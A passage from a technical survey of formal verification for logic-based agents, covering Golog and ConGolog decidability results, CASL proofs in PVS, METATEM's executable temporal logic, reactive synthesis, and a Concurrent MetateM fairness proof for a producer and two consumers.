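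If φ(s) is PhotoStored(q, s), the proof succeeds, because regression through takePhoto(q) gives q = q whichever photo the program deletes. The proof fails if φ(s) is PhotoStored(c, s), where c is a photo the owner wants to keep, because the program can choose to delete c. Adding a test repairs the program: (πp.((p ≠ c)?; deletePhoto(p))); takePhoto(q). But if c is the only photo in memory, the repaired program has no legal execution, so the verification formula is true for every φ. A verifier should therefore prove both formulas.

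Wooldridge and Ciancarini's method begins by deriving a logical theory from the agent's program text. Much of this work is unnecessary for Golog because its semantics is already defined in logic, an advantage that *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) also points out. But the agent plans with the same axioms that the proof uses as its model of the environment. If deletion always succeeds according to the axioms but sometimes fails on the real phone, the agent will make bad plans and the verifier will approve them.

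Do relates only the beginning and end of an execution. This is not enough for concurrent programs, since one may act while another is halfway through, and it is useless for an agent that never stops. *ConGolog, a concurrent programming language based on the situation calculus* (De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque, 2000) therefore defines execution one step at a time. Trans(δ, s, δ′, s′) means that program δ can take one step from situation s to s′, after which δ′ remains to be run. Final(δ, s) means that δ may stop in s. Do(δ, s, s′) then holds if some series of steps leads from δ in s to a program that may stop in s′. These formulas quantify over programs, so ConGolog represents programs as terms of the logic. For programs without concurrency, the two definitions of Do agree (*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction*, 2024).

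### CASL: proofs about a meeting scheduler

ConGolog is also the basis of CASL, the Cognitive Agents Specification Language. In *The Cognitive Agents Specification Language and Verification Environment for Multiagent Systems*, Shapiro, Lespérance and Levesque (2002) combined ConGolog with formulas about what agents know and want. They encoded everything for PVS, an interactive environment for writing formal specifications and checking proofs (SRI, *A Tutorial Introduction to PVS*). CASL defines knowledge by possible worlds, so it idealizes its agents as unlimited reasoners.

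Shapiro and colleagues' example is a system that schedules meetings. Organizer agents send requests to personal agents, each of which manages one person's calendar. A personal agent accepts a request if the calendar has no conflicting meeting and otherwise declines. It also reminds its owner when a meeting is less than fifteen minutes away, which takes priority over answering requests. In the instance they specify, one organizer wants users 1 and 3 from 12:00 to 2:00 and another wants users 2 and 3 from 1:30 to 2:45. The meetings overlap, so there are two kinds of run, depending on which organizer gets user 3.

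Shapiro and colleagues' main theorem, proved in PVS, is that every ConGolog program without "while" loops or the operator δ* terminates. Loops over a fixed list are allowed. The proof assigns each program a length, the largest number of actions and tests it can perform. An action or a test has length 1, the length of a sequential or concurrent program is the sum of the lengths of its parts, and a choice between two programs has the length of the longer one. For example, a loop over three rooms with two actions in each has length 6. Every legal step reduces the length of the remaining program, which is a natural number and so cannot decrease forever.

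The PVS encoding represents πx.δ as a function that returns a program for each x. This unexpectedly allowed the function to return one action for x = 1, two for x = 2, and so on. Each execution of the program would still end, but the program would have no maximum length. Shapiro and colleagues therefore required the function to return programs with the same structure for every x, and proved that each execution step preserves this restriction.

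They describe part of the proof in detail, which gives an idea of how much the user had to do. To prove the lemma that every step shortens the program, the user tells PVS to use induction on the program, and PVS generates a separate case for each kind of construct. For a test, the user asks for simplification and then tells PVS to expand the definitions of Trans and length. A successful test leaves the empty program, which has length 0, so the goal becomes 0 < 1, which PVS can prove itself. PVS handled the routine logic, but people had to invent the measure, notice the problem with π, choose the lemmas and direct the proof.

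The theorem covers the organizers but not the personal agents, which can respond to new requests indefinitely. Shapiro and colleagues argue informally that the whole system should terminate, because personal agents act only in response to organizers and each response is finite. They left the formal proof to future work, along with proofs that the system schedules meetings correctly. The instance above would run forever because its clock never stops, though a time limit on the clock would fix this. Their definition of termination is also fairly weak. It only rules out infinite executions, so a program stuck waiting for a condition that never becomes true counts as terminating.

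Shapiro's later thesis, *Specifying and verifying multiagent systems using the cognitive agents specification language (CASL)*, specifies three multi-agent systems and proves some of their properties. It also adds a framework for verifying ConGolog programs part by part.

### Why full automation is impossible in general

Ideally, a user would enter a program and a temporal specification and get a yes or no without guiding the proof, but no algorithm can do this for all Golog programs. One reason is that any first-order formulas may describe the initial situation, S₀. The axioms imply that the one-line program φ? has a legal execution if and only if they imply that φ holds in S₀, and no algorithm can decide this in general because first-order logic is undecidable. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) also attributes the undecidability of verifying arbitrary Golog programs to the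 underlying logic.

Even with complete knowledge of the initial situation, no general algorithm can decide whether a Golog program meets its specification. A Golog program can simulate a computer with unlimited memory, using one fluent for the symbol in each memory cell and one action for each step of the computation. The specification ◇Halted is then true exactly if the computer stops, which no general algorithm can decide, by Turing's result.

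Jens Claßen and Gerhard Lakemeyer described an automatic verifier for non-terminating Golog programs in 2008, but it may itself run forever. Later researchers looked for restrictions that guarantee an answer. Hofmann and Claßen (2024), in *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments*, give one combination that works:

- Formulas belong to a decidable part of first-order logic that has only two variables but can count objects.
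- The axioms that determine which objects an action affects contain no circular dependencies between fluents.
- The program names all its actions in advance, so π can choose only from a finite list.

Dropping any one of these restrictions while keeping the other two makes verification undecidable again.

### Bounded action theories

De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi instead restrict the number of objects that have properties at the same time. An action theory is a set of situation calculus axioms for some domain. It is bounded if, for some number b, each fluent is true of fewer than b objects, or combinations of objects, in every executable situation. The objects can differ from one situation to another.

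The main example is a warehouse with k storage locations and a shipping dock. An item can arrive only when the dock is empty, the robot can move an item only to an empty location, and items leave only from the dock. The warehouse therefore never holds more than k + 1 items, although infinitely many may pass through it. By contrast, the simulated computer above can fill more and more memory cells, so no fixed bound b holds for it.

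De Giacomo and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for bounded theories, even when the initial description is incomplete. The main idea is that an item's identity does not matter. Suppose crate 17 is on the dock. If crate 4,012 were there instead, the robot could take corresponding actions and get corresponding results, so the two situations can count as one state. With a single storage location, only four patterns of occupied places remain. The verifier needs names to follow individual crates from one step to the next, but a finite number is enough because it can reuse a name after its crate has left. The infinite system thus reduces to a finite one that satisfies the same specifications, and an exhaustive search can check it. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes exponential time.

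The specifications are formulas of a first-order version of the μ-calculus, a temporal logic that includes both linear temporal logic and CTL. For the warehouse, one can prove that it is always possible to reach a situation in which every item has been shipped, and that it is always possible to clear the dock in one step. Clearing another location may take two steps, because if the warehouse is full, the robot first has to ship the item on the dock. The logic cannot express that a crate, once shipped, could come back later, since it can follow an object only while some fluent is true of it. A designer can sometimes get around this by adding a fluent that stores the crate's name.

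These results concern what the robot could do, but a bad program might still never make it ship anything. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues (2016), in *Verifying ConGolog programs on bounded situation calculus theories*, extended decidability to the programs themselves. After πx chooses a crate, the rest of the program mentions that crate, so there could be infinitely many remaining programs. To avoid this, they stored the chosen objects separately from the program text. The number of stored objects cannot exceed the number of variables in the program.

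De Giacomo and colleagues argue that many real domains are bounded, because planes, parking lots and phone memories have limited capacity. If a theory has no bound, the designer can impose one by ruling out any action that would exceed it. This is accurate for a phone that refuses to take another photo when its memory is full. But if the real phone deletes an old photo instead, a proof about the bounded theory does not apply to it. A designer can also let facts expire, so that a robot forgets where an object is after a certain number of actions unless it sees the object again. It is decidable whether a theory with a bounded initial situation always stays within a given bound b.

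Forgetting limits what the agent stores, but not what exists in the world. This may be the more natural restriction for a deductive agent, because it uses its stored formulas to choose actions. De Giacomo, Lespérance and colleagues study such agents, with incomplete information and a bounded set of beliefs, in *Progression and Verification of Situation Calculus Agents with Bounded Beliefs*.

### Robots in an environment that acts on its own

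Hofmann and Claßen (AAAI 2025) use the three restrictions listed earlier and need no bound on the number of objects. They divide the actions into those of the agent and those of the environment, and the environment may act any number of times before the agent's next turn. Their tool builds a finite graph whose states record what remains of the Golog program, which effects have accumulated, and what the specification still requires. Every execution satisfies the specification if and only if every state where the Golog program may stop satisfies it. If some executions fail, the tool looks for a policy, a way of making the agent's choices that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does.

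In one test, a robot collects dirty dishes from several rooms while the environment can put used dishes in any room, each dish at most once. The specification was ◇□¬∃x∃y DirtyDish(x, y), which on a finite run means that no room contains a dirty dish at the end. The times below are for building the graph and finding a policy on a laptop processor.

| Rooms | Dishes | States in the graph | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
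| 1 | 1 | 22 | 2.6 seconds |
| 2 | 1 | 109 | 69 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 150 | 155 seconds |
| 3 | 1 | 483 | 31 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | – | none within 2 hours |
| 1 | 3 | – | none within 2 hours |

In the other test, a robot moved boxes between two shelves. Each box contained an unknown number of objects, and nobody knew which of them were fragile. The environment could make the robot drop a box, which broke the fragile objects inside unless the robot had added bubble wrap. The program found a policy for one box in 12 seconds and for two boxes in 3.7 hours, but not for three boxes within the four-hour limit.

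First-order formulas can describe everything in a box without listing it, so the unlimited contents of the boxes did not cause the difficulty. The boxes themselves required more computation because the robot's program refers to each one by name. Hofmann and Claßen attribute part of the growth in computation to the order in which the robot handles the boxes. The order makes no difference to the task, but their program examines every possible order. They suggest detecting such symmetries to speed it up.

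## METATEM: running a temporal specification directly

With Golog, the designer writes a program and a specification, and the verifier has to prove that the program satisfies the specification. With METATEM, which Howard Barringer, Michael Fisher, Dov Gabbay, Graham Gough and Richard Owens introduced in 1989, the designer writes only the specification, in temporal logic. An interpreter runs it by building, one moment at a time, a sequence in which the formulas are true. Whether this removes the need for verification depends on what the interpreter can guarantee.

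### Declarative past, imperative future

METATEM grew out of Gabbay's separation theorem for linear temporal logic. According to this theorem, every formula built with "since" and "until" is equivalent to a combination, using only "and", "or" and "not", of formulas that each concern the past alone, the present alone or the future alone. For example, let ◆A mean that A holds now or held at some earlier moment. The formula

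◇(give ∧ ◆ask)

means that the client will receive something at some point and will have asked by then. The request may lie in the past or in the future. Separating these cases gives

(◆ask ∧ ◇give) ∨ ◇(ask ∧ ◇give)

Either the client has already asked and will receive, or it will ask and then receive. (For simplicity, the present counts here as part of both the past and the future.) A little propositional logic turns this formula into two rules:

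- true ⇒ ◇give
- ¬◆ask ⇒ ◇(ask ∧ ◇give)

The second rule means that a client who has not asked yet will ask and then receive. Its left side is a statement about the past, which the agent can look up in the record of the run, and its right side works as an order to make something true. Gabbay called this reading "declarative past, imperative future". In *An introduction to executable temporal logics*, Fisher (1996) describes METATEM as a development of Gabbay's earlier language USF, with more operators and a more practical normal form.

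### Separated Normal Form

Before running a specification, METATEM translates it into Separated Normal Form (SNF), which allows only three kinds of rule. A literal is a proposition or its negation, and the proposition *start* is true only at moment 0.

| Kind of rule | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | start ⇒ (a disjunction of literals) | start ⇒ (sad ∨ optimistic) |
| Step | (a conjunction of literals) ⇒ ○(a disjunction of literals) | (sad ∧ ¬optimistic) ⇒ ○sad |
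| Sometime | (a conjunction of literals) ⇒ ◇(one literal) | optimistic ⇒ ◇¬sad |

Every rule applies at every moment, so the whole program is one long conjunction under an "always".

The translation replaces the other temporal operators with new propositions. To remove ●A ("previously A") from a formula, it introduces a proposition y with the rules start ⇒ ¬y, A ⇒ ○y and ¬A ⇒ ○¬y. Then y is true exactly when A was true one moment earlier. Because y stores the relevant part of the run's record, the agent no longer needs to search that record.

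"Until" takes more rules. The earlier example request → (reply U ack), where *ack* is the acknowledgement, becomes seven rules with a new proposition w, for "still waiting":

- start ⇒ (¬request ∨ ack ∨ reply)
- start ⇒ (¬request ∨ ack ∨ w)
- true ⇒ ○(¬request ∨ ack ∨ reply)
- true ⇒ ○(¬request ∨ ack ∨ w)
- w ⇒ ○(ack ∨ reply)
- w ⇒ ○(ack ∨ w)
- request ⇒ ◇ack

The first six rules express "unless", and only the sometime rule at the end requires the acknowledgement to arrive.

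### The execution algorithm

A formula of the form ◇l is an eventuality. At each moment there are two ways to deal with it, because ◇l is equivalent to l ∨ ○◇l: the interpreter can make l true now or pass the eventuality on to the next moment. It keeps a list of the eventualities that are still outstanding and works as follows:

1. Use the initial rules to find the possible first states. The list of eventualities is empty.
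2. Choose a possible state, making as many outstanding eventualities true as possible and trying the oldest first. If no rule constrains a proposition, leave it false.
3. Remove the eventualities that the new state satisfies from the list, and add any new ones that the sometime rules produce.
4. If the state contains a contradiction, or an eventuality has waited longer than a fixed limit, go back to the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative. If there is none, the execution fails.
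5. Find the step rules whose left sides are true, use their right sides as constraints on the next state, and return to step 2.

*Exploring the Future with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Fisher and Ghidini, 2008) demonstrates the algorithm with a car that tries to start its engine. "Announce" means broadcasting the message "here we go!" to other agents.

1. start ⇒ ¬moving
2. ¬moving ⇒ ○startEngine
3. startEngine ⇒ ○(startFails ∨ started)
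4. true ⇒ ○¬(startFails ∧ moving)
5. startEngine ⇒ ◇moving
6. startFails ⇒ ○startFails
7. (started ∧ moving) ⇒ ○announce
8. announce ⇒ ○(startFails ∨ moving)

The table follows their execution, leaving out repeated attempts to start the engine.

| Moment | The interpreter makes true | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | rule 1 | continue |
| 1 | startEngine | rule 2 | continue, with ◇moving outstanding |
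| 2 | startFails | one alternative of rule 3 | dead end, go back |
| 2 | started, moving | the other alternative, and rule 5 | continue |
| 3 | announce | rule 7 | continue |
| 4 | startFails | one alternative of rule 8 | dead end, go back |
| 4 | moving | the other alternative | continue |

At moment 2, the state with startFails contains no contradiction. But rule 6 keeps startFails true forever, so rule 4 keeps the car from moving, and the eventuality ◇moving can never come true. The interpreter has to build more states along this branch before it abandons the branch and tries the alternative.

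### When the interpreter finds a model

A set of rules is satisfiable if it has at least one model, a sequence of moments in which all the rules are true. Fisher states as the main theorem about the algorithm that if the interpreter always tries the oldest outstanding eventualities first, it builds a model of a set of propositional rules exactly when the set is satisfiable.

When two goals compete, trying the oldest first helps keep either from being postponed forever. Fisher's *Agent Deliberation in an Executable Temporal Framework* uses the example of a planetary rover with the rule detect(X) ⇒ ◇explore(X) and a ban on exploring water and minerals at the same moment. In his test, the rover detects both at moments 0, 1 and 2, minerals at moment 3 and water at moment 4. With the oldest goal first, it alternates between exploring minerals and water from moment 1 to moment 6, and then has no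 goals left. If it always tried minerals first and kept detecting new ones, it would never explore the water, although the rules have a model in which it explores both.

The waiting limit in step 4 has to grow exponentially with the size of the rule set. Take n propositions as the digits of a binary number. Roughly n² step rules can describe a counter that starts at 0 and increases by one at every moment, and a few more rules can keep a proposition *done* false until every digit is 1. The eventuality ◇done then takes 2ⁿ − 1 moments to satisfy, which is 1,023 for ten digits and over a million for twenty. With a limit proportional to the size of the rule set, the interpreter would give up too early once n was large enough.

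An exponential limit is also sufficient, because every satisfiable set of propositional rules has a model that passes through a limited number of states and then repeats a cycle forever. Gaintzarain Ibarmia notes that languages in the imperative-future tradition either restrict eventualities or calculate a limit from this small model property. An agent that acts in real time may still follow a hopeless branch for a very long time before an exponential limit stops it.

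Fisher also proves a more general version of the theorem, in which the interpreter may reorder the list of eventualities between moments as long as the ordering is fair. Fairness means that if an eventuality stays outstanding forever, the interpreter must keep trying it from some point on. Fisher uses this freedom to let agents deliberate about their goals. His example is an agent that wants to be famous, sleep, eat lunch and make lunch, in that order. It has no plan for becoming famous, so it moves that goal to the end of the list, and it moves making lunch to the front because it can't eat lunch otherwise. The reordering function can be arbitrary Prolog code, so a verifier who relies on the theorem must first prove that this code is fair.

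Later versions of METATEM add beliefs and a limit on how deeply the agent may reason about what others believe. In a football example, an attacker with the ball slightly prefers to shoot. If the limit lets him reason far enough about his teammates' beliefs, he works out that he should pass; otherwise he shoots. The rules are the same in both cases, so a proof about this agent also has to take the limit into account.

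### The cost of the logic

A. Prasad Sistla and Edmund Clarke proved in 1985 that deciding whether a set of propositional temporal rules has a model is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the rules, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. The counter shows that even the shortest model may be exponentially long. A decision procedure can still examine the moments one at a time and discard most of the earlier ones, so its main limit is time rather than memory.

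No proof system for first-order temporal logic can be both sound and complete, because such a system would let us solve the halting problem. For any computer program, one can write a first-order temporal formula D that describes its execution, with one moment for each step. The formula D → □¬halted is then valid exactly when the program runs forever. With a sound and complete proof system, we could run the program while searching for a proof of this formula. Eventually either the program would halt or the search would find a proof, so we could decide whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. This argument does not apply to ordinary first-order logic because it cannot express that every moment comes only finitely many steps after the start.

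Some designers of executable temporal logics have responded by restricting the language. TEMPLOG, which extends the logic programming language Prolog, does not allow "eventually" in the conclusion of a rule, and Marianne Baudinet proved its inference rules complete. Tempura, based on a logic of time intervals, leaves out both "eventually" and "or", so its interpreter never has to backtrack.

Fisher instead keeps the full language for METATEM. He points out that well-behaved fragments of first-order temporal logic are hard to find and quite restrictive, and that completeness would be lost anyway once agents run concurrently and exchange messages. The drawback is that failure becomes less informative. If the rules are propositional and the interpreter can try every alternative, a failed execution shows that the rules have no model. With first-order rules, the interpreter may search forever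 without establishing whether a model exists.

### What direct execution saves

*Execution*, a textbook chapter on METATEM, lists refinement, synthesis and direct execution as the most common ways to get from a specification to a program. In refinement, the designer rewrites the specification step by step until it is close to program code, and must prove each step correct. Fisher thinks direct execution avoids many of these proofs, but that the execution itself is likely to take a lot of computation.

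Nobody has to prove that the car's code implements the eight rules, because the interpreter runs the rules directly and there is no other code. One proof that the execution algorithm is correct covers every METATEM program, though the software that implements the algorithm still needs checking.

However, a designer may not know what the rules imply. Suppose startFails holds at some moment. By rule 6 it holds at every later moment, so by rule 4 the car never moves again. Rule 2 then makes the car try to start its engine once more, and rule 5 requires it to move eventually, which is a contradiction. The rules therefore imply

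□¬startFails

Fisher and Ghidini introduce the car as an agent whose engine may fail to start, but in every model of their rules the engine starts. The interpreter can avoid startFails because it chooses the outcome itself. An agent with a real engine can't make that choice, and a single failed start makes it impossible to satisfy the rules. To allow for failures, a designer would have to weaken rule 5, for example by requiring that the car eventually either move or report a failed start. Finding this problem took a proof about the rules, even though the rules were already the program.

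### Specifications that no agent can guarantee

The difference between satisfiable and realizable specifications is already visible in two rules:

- p ⇒ ○e
- ¬p ⇒ ○¬e

The agent controls p and the environment controls e. These rules are satisfiable, since they hold if p and e are always true. But they require the agent to predict the environment, which can observe p and set e to the opposite value at the next moment. No agent can guarantee the rules, so they are not realizable. If we exchange p and e, the agent can easily satisfy the rules by copying what the environment did one moment earlier.

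A specification φ is realizable if there is a function f from finite histories of inputs to outputs such that φ holds for *every* infinite sequence of inputs when the agent responds according to f. Satisfiability requires only one sequence of inputs and outputs for which φ holds. METATEM's theorem is about satisfiability, so it gives no guarantee when the environment chooses the inputs.

Computing a suitable function f, or showing that none exists, is the problem of reactive synthesis. *The Imperative future* (Barringer 1996), a book about METATEM and its relatives, has a separate chapter on synthesis. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for linear temporal logic, so in the worst case the time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A standard method translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that reads the run and determines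 whether the formula holds. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase. The method then treats the result as a game between the agent and the environment and computes which of them can force a win. If the environment can, the designer can see from its winning strategy why the specification is not realizable.

Many practical specifications avoid the worst case. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a large class of them called GR(1), in which the agent must achieve certain goals repeatedly as long as the environment keeps meeting certain conditions. For this class, the time needed is at most cubic in the number of states, though the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of propositions. Researchers have used the method to generate an arbiter for ARM's AMBA bus, a standard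 connection between the components of a chip. The arbiter decides which component gets access next, much like the server with two clients.

Tools for full linear temporal logic compete each year in SYNTCOMP, whose benchmarks include arbiters, load balancers and bus controllers. Strix dominated the tracks for this logic for years. In 2025 Jan Křetínský and colleagues presented SemML, which had won the realizability tracks of the 2024 competition by using machine learning to guide its exploration of the game. In the same year Philippe Heim and Rayna Dimitrova presented Issy, a tool for specifications with numerical variables that can take infinitely many values. Synthesis is undecidable in that setting, so Issy may never reach an answer. Hofmann and Claßen's tool for Golog agents also solves a synthesis problem.

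### Messages that cannot be taken back

The METATEM interpreter explores its alternatives while the agent is running. That works as long as the abandoned states exist only in the interpreter's memory. Once the agent has broadcast a message, other agents may have acted on it, so Fisher does not let the interpreter backtrack past a broadcast. In the car example this did no harm, because the bad choice at moment 4 came after the announcement at moment 3. Suppose instead that an agent has to answer an order for goods:

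- start ⇒ (accept ∨ decline)
- start ⇒ ¬stock
- accept ⇒ ○deliver
- ¬stock ⇒ ○¬deliver

The only way to satisfy these rules is to decline. If the interpreter tries *accept* first, it finds a contradiction at the next moment. It can then go back and choose *decline* if accepting was only an internal step. If *accept* was a broadcast, the customer already has the message and the execution fails, even though the rules have a model. The theorem therefore does not carry over to agents that send messages while they are still searching.

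Inputs cause the same problem. Suppose the last three rules are replaced with accept ⇒ ○supplied, where *supplied* depends on a wholesaler. The specification is realizable, because an agent that declines satisfies it whatever the wholesaler does. METATEM may still accept the order, find that no goods arrive, and need to change a decision it has already made. A synthesis tool examines all possible inputs before the agent starts, so it would produce an agent that declines.

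Fisher suggests two ways to design around the restriction on broadcasts. An agent can create a separate planning agent, keep reacting to events while the planning agent searches, and act on the plan when it is ready. Or the designer can write the rules so that the agent broadcasts only after its internal search has ended. Both approaches rely on the designer to keep thinking separate from acting.

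### A wrong specification, faithfully executed

Even an interpreter that never fails can only do what the rules require. In *METATEM*, Fisher illustrates the language with a simpler car that obeys the rule (moving ∧ go) ⇒ ○(overheat ∨ empty). The car receives *go* as a message and sends *overheat* and *empty* as messages. If another agent tells the moving car to go, the rule makes it report at the next moment that it has overheated or run out of fuel, even if neither is true. A second rule is go ⇒ ◇moving. Because *moving* is an internal proposition, the interpreter satisfies this rule by recording in its memory that the car is moving, even if the wheels are not turning.

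These mistakes are easy to find in a program of three rules. Fisher and two colleagues also used METATEM to simulate railway signalling, and their rules include the following:

- [station(S) ∧ request(T, S)] ⇒ ◇permit(T, S)
- [station(S) ∧ permit(T₁, S) ∧ permit(T₂, S)] ⇒ (T₁ = T₂)

Suppose a designer uses only two rules for a station with a single platform. Every train that asks to enter eventually gets permission, and the station never admits two trains at the same moment. If two trains ask to enter, the interpreter can admit one at moment 1 and the other at moment 2, while the first is still at the platform. This satisfies both rules, but the designer wanted to keep two trains from being in the station together, not just from entering at the same moment. To find the error before trains collide, someone has to state the intended requirement as a separate formula and try to prove it from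 the rules.

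## Concurrent MetateM: proving that two clients are both served

In Concurrent MetateM, several METATEM agents run at the same time and send each other messages. Fisher and Wooldridge published a method for verifying such systems in 1993. In one of their examples, an agent gives out a resource and two others ask for it, much like the earlier server with clients a and b. That server could leave b waiting forever if a kept asking. One client in Fisher and Wooldridge's system also asks at every moment, but they prove that both clients receive the resource infinitely often.

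### Three agents and their messages

A Concurrent MetateM agent has an interface, a set of temporal rules, and a history of what was true at each moment so far. The interface names the agent and lists the messages it can receive and send. Every message is a proposition. When an agent makes one of its outgoing propositions true, it broadcasts the message to all other agents, and the proposition becomes true for every agent whose interface accepts it. Fisher points out that broadcasting suits open systems, where an agent cannot know all the others it might deal with.

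In each cycle, the agent adds incoming messages to its history, then applies its rules as in METATEM. An outstanding eventuality, such as ◇give₁, is a commitment of the agent.

| Agent | Receives | Sends | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer (rp) | ask₁, ask₂ | give₁, give₂ | ●ask₁ ⇒ ◇give₁; ●ask₂ ⇒ ◇give₂; start ⇒ □¬(give₁ ∧ give₂) |
| Consumer 1 (rc₁) | give₁ | ask₁ | start ⇒ ask₁; ●ask₁ ⇒ ask₁ |
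| Consumer 2 (rc₂) | ask₁, give₂ | ask₂ | ●(ask₁ ∧ ¬ask₂) ⇒ ask₂ |

These rules use "previously" (●) on the left where Separated Normal Form would use "next" (○) on the right, so ●ask₁ ⇒ ask₁ means the same as ask₁ ⇒ ○ask₁. The producer must eventually give to anyone who asks, but never to both consumers at the same moment. Consumer 1 asks at every moment. Consumer 2 asks if, one moment earlier, it heard consumer 1 ask and did not itself ask.

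Suppose the agents run in step, messages take one moment to arrive, and the producer tries its oldest commitment first. If two commitments are equally old, it serves consumer 1. The system then runs as follows.

| Moment | Reaches the producer | Producer sends | Consumer 1 sends | Consumer 2 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | ask₁ | – |
| 1 | ask₁ | – | ask₁ | – |
| 2 | ask₁ | give₁ | ask₁ | ask₂ |
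| 3 | ask₁, ask₂ | give₁ | ask₁ | – |
| 4 | ask₁ | give₁ | ask₁ | ask₂ |
| 5 | ask₁, ask₂ | give₂ | ask₁ | – |
| 6 | ask₁ | give₁ | ask₁ | ask₂ |
| 7 | ask₁, ask₂ | give₂ | ask₁ | – |

The first conflict comes at moment 4, when the producer becomes committed to both consumers at once. It gives to consumer 1, which leaves the commitment to consumer 2 as the oldest at moment 5. From then on, the producer alternates between the two.

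### Temporal Belief Logic and the deduction model

The proposition ask₁ is true for consumer 1 at moment 0, but the producer does not receive it until moment 1. A logic for the whole system must therefore specify which agent's state a proposition belongs to. Fisher and Wooldridge's Temporal Belief Logic, which derives from the logics in Wooldridge's doctoral thesis, adds an operator [i] for each agent i to linear temporal logic. The formula [i]φ means that φ is in agent i's current state. At moment 0, [rc₁]ask₁ is true and [rp]ask₁ is false.

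The order of the operators matters. □[rp]give₁ means that the producer gives to consumer 1 at every moment, whereas [rp]□give₁ means only that the formula □give₁ is in the producer's state now. Whether the producer then acts accordingly depends on the interpreter.

This way of treating belief comes from Kurt Konolige's deduction model. Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, represented an agent by an initial set of beliefs and a deduction process that derives some of their logical consequences, though not necessarily all. Formally, agent i has a set Δ of stored formulas and a set ρ of inference rules, and

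[i]φ is true exactly if Δ ⊢ρ φ

This is the same relation by which a deductive agent selects its actions, so [i]Do(α) means that agent i can derive Do(α).

For example, suppose an agent's only inference rule lets it derive B from A and A → B. It stores the formulas empty and asked → ¬empty (if a client has asked, the queue is not empty). These formulas imply that no client has asked, but the agent cannot derive this with its one rule, so by Konolige's definition it does not believe it. Under the possible-worlds semantics, the agent would have to believe that no client has asked.

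Konolige assumed that agents apply their rules wherever they can, so his agents still have unlimited time. They immediately believe even a conclusion that takes a billion steps to derive. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) proposed a logic in which an agent extends its beliefs by a finite computation. The logic doesn't specify this computation, but under certain conditions an agent can reason soundly about another agent's beliefs by using its own computation to simulate the other's.

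Concurrent MetateM needs little of this generality. Its agents do not draw long chains of conclusions between moments, and [i] mainly keeps the three agents' states separate.

### Assumptions about the agents

The logic by itself does not imply that agents follow their rules or that messages arrive, so Fisher and Wooldridge add axioms that describe how Concurrent MetateM systems behave. The following seven principles, each of which holds at every moment, are enough to prove their result about the consumers.

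| Principle | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Start | start ⇒ [i]start | All agents begin at moment 0. |
| Rules | [i](A ⇒ B), for each rule A ⇒ B of agent i | An agent never loses its rules. |
| Obedience | ([i](A ⇒ B) ∧ [i]A) ⇒ [i]B | If the left side of a rule is in the agent's state, so is the right side. |
| Memory | [i]A ⇒ ○[i]●A | At the next moment, the agent's history shows that A was true. |
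| Definite states | [i]¬p ≡ ¬[i]p, and [i](A ∧ B) ≡ ([i]A ∧ [i]B) | Every proposition is either true or false for the agent. |
| Delivery | [i]p ⇒ ○[j]p, if i sends p and j accepts it | Every message arrives at the next moment. |
| Commitment | [i]◇p ⇒ ◇[i]p | If an agent is committed to p, it eventually makes p true. |

Here p is a single proposition, while A and B can be longer formulas.

### Consumer 1 asks at every moment

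Fisher and Wooldridge take 18 steps to prove □[rc₁]ask₁. With the principles above, the proof is a short induction:

1. start ⇒ [rc₁]start, by Start.
2. [rc₁](start ⇒ ask₁), by Rules.
3. start ⇒ [rc₁]ask₁, from 1 and 2 by Obedience.
4. [rc₁]ask₁ ⇒ ○[rc₁]●ask₁, by Memory.
5. [rc₁](●ask₁ ⇒ ask₁), by Rules.
6. [rc₁]ask₁ ⇒ ○[rc₁]ask₁, from 4 and 5 by Obedience.
7. □[rc₁]ask₁, from 3 and 6 by induction.

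Consumer 1 asks at moment 0 (step 3), and if it asks at one moment, it also asks at the next (step 6). The desired property is already strong enough for the induction, which is unusual for safety properties.

Three of Fisher and Wooldridge's 18 proof steps appear to cite the axiom listed just before the one they need. This does not affect the conclusion, but a proof-checking program would have reported it.

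### Both consumers are served

The main theorem is that the producer gives to each consumer infinitely often:

□◇[rp]give₁ ∧ □◇[rp]give₂

Consumer 1 sends ask₁ at every moment, so by Delivery ask₁ is in the states of both the producer and consumer 2 at every moment from 1 onwards.

The proof that consumer 2 asks infinitely often is a little harder. If consumer 2 is not asking at some moment t after moment 0, its state contains ¬ask₂, by the principle of definite states, and also ask₁. By Memory, its state at t + 1 contains ●(ask₁ ∧ ¬ask₂), so its only rule makes it ask at t + 1. Consumer 2 therefore asks at least once in any two successive moments after moment 0. By Delivery, the producer also receives ask₂ infinitely often.

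Whenever ask₂ reaches the producer, Memory and the second rule put ◇give₂ into its state at the next moment. Commitment turns [rp]◇give₂ into ◇[rp]give₂, so the producer eventually gives to consumer 2. Since this happens after every request and the requests never stop, the producer gives to consumer 2 infinitely often. The argument for consumer 1 is the same.

Fisher and Wooldridge omit one of the proofs leading to their theorem, but a counterexample shows that the argument needs the principle of commitment. A producer could give to consumer 1 at every moment and keep ◇give₂ in its state forever. It would satisfy the other six principles and its second rule, which requires ◇give₂ to be in its state, but consumer 2 would never receive anything.

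A weaker principle about single cycles would not help either. One could require that an agent with a commitment either satisfies it now or carries it over:

[i]◇p ⇒ ([i]p ∨ ○[i]◇p)

The unfair producer satisfies this too, because it carries the commitment over at every moment. To exclude it, the verifier has to assume something about the whole infinite run, or look at how the interpreter chooses between commitments.

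### How long a consumer has to wait

The principle of commitment does not follow from METATEM's correctness theorem here. The theorem does not cover agents that broadcast messages while they are still searching, and the producer broadcasts a message every time it gives.

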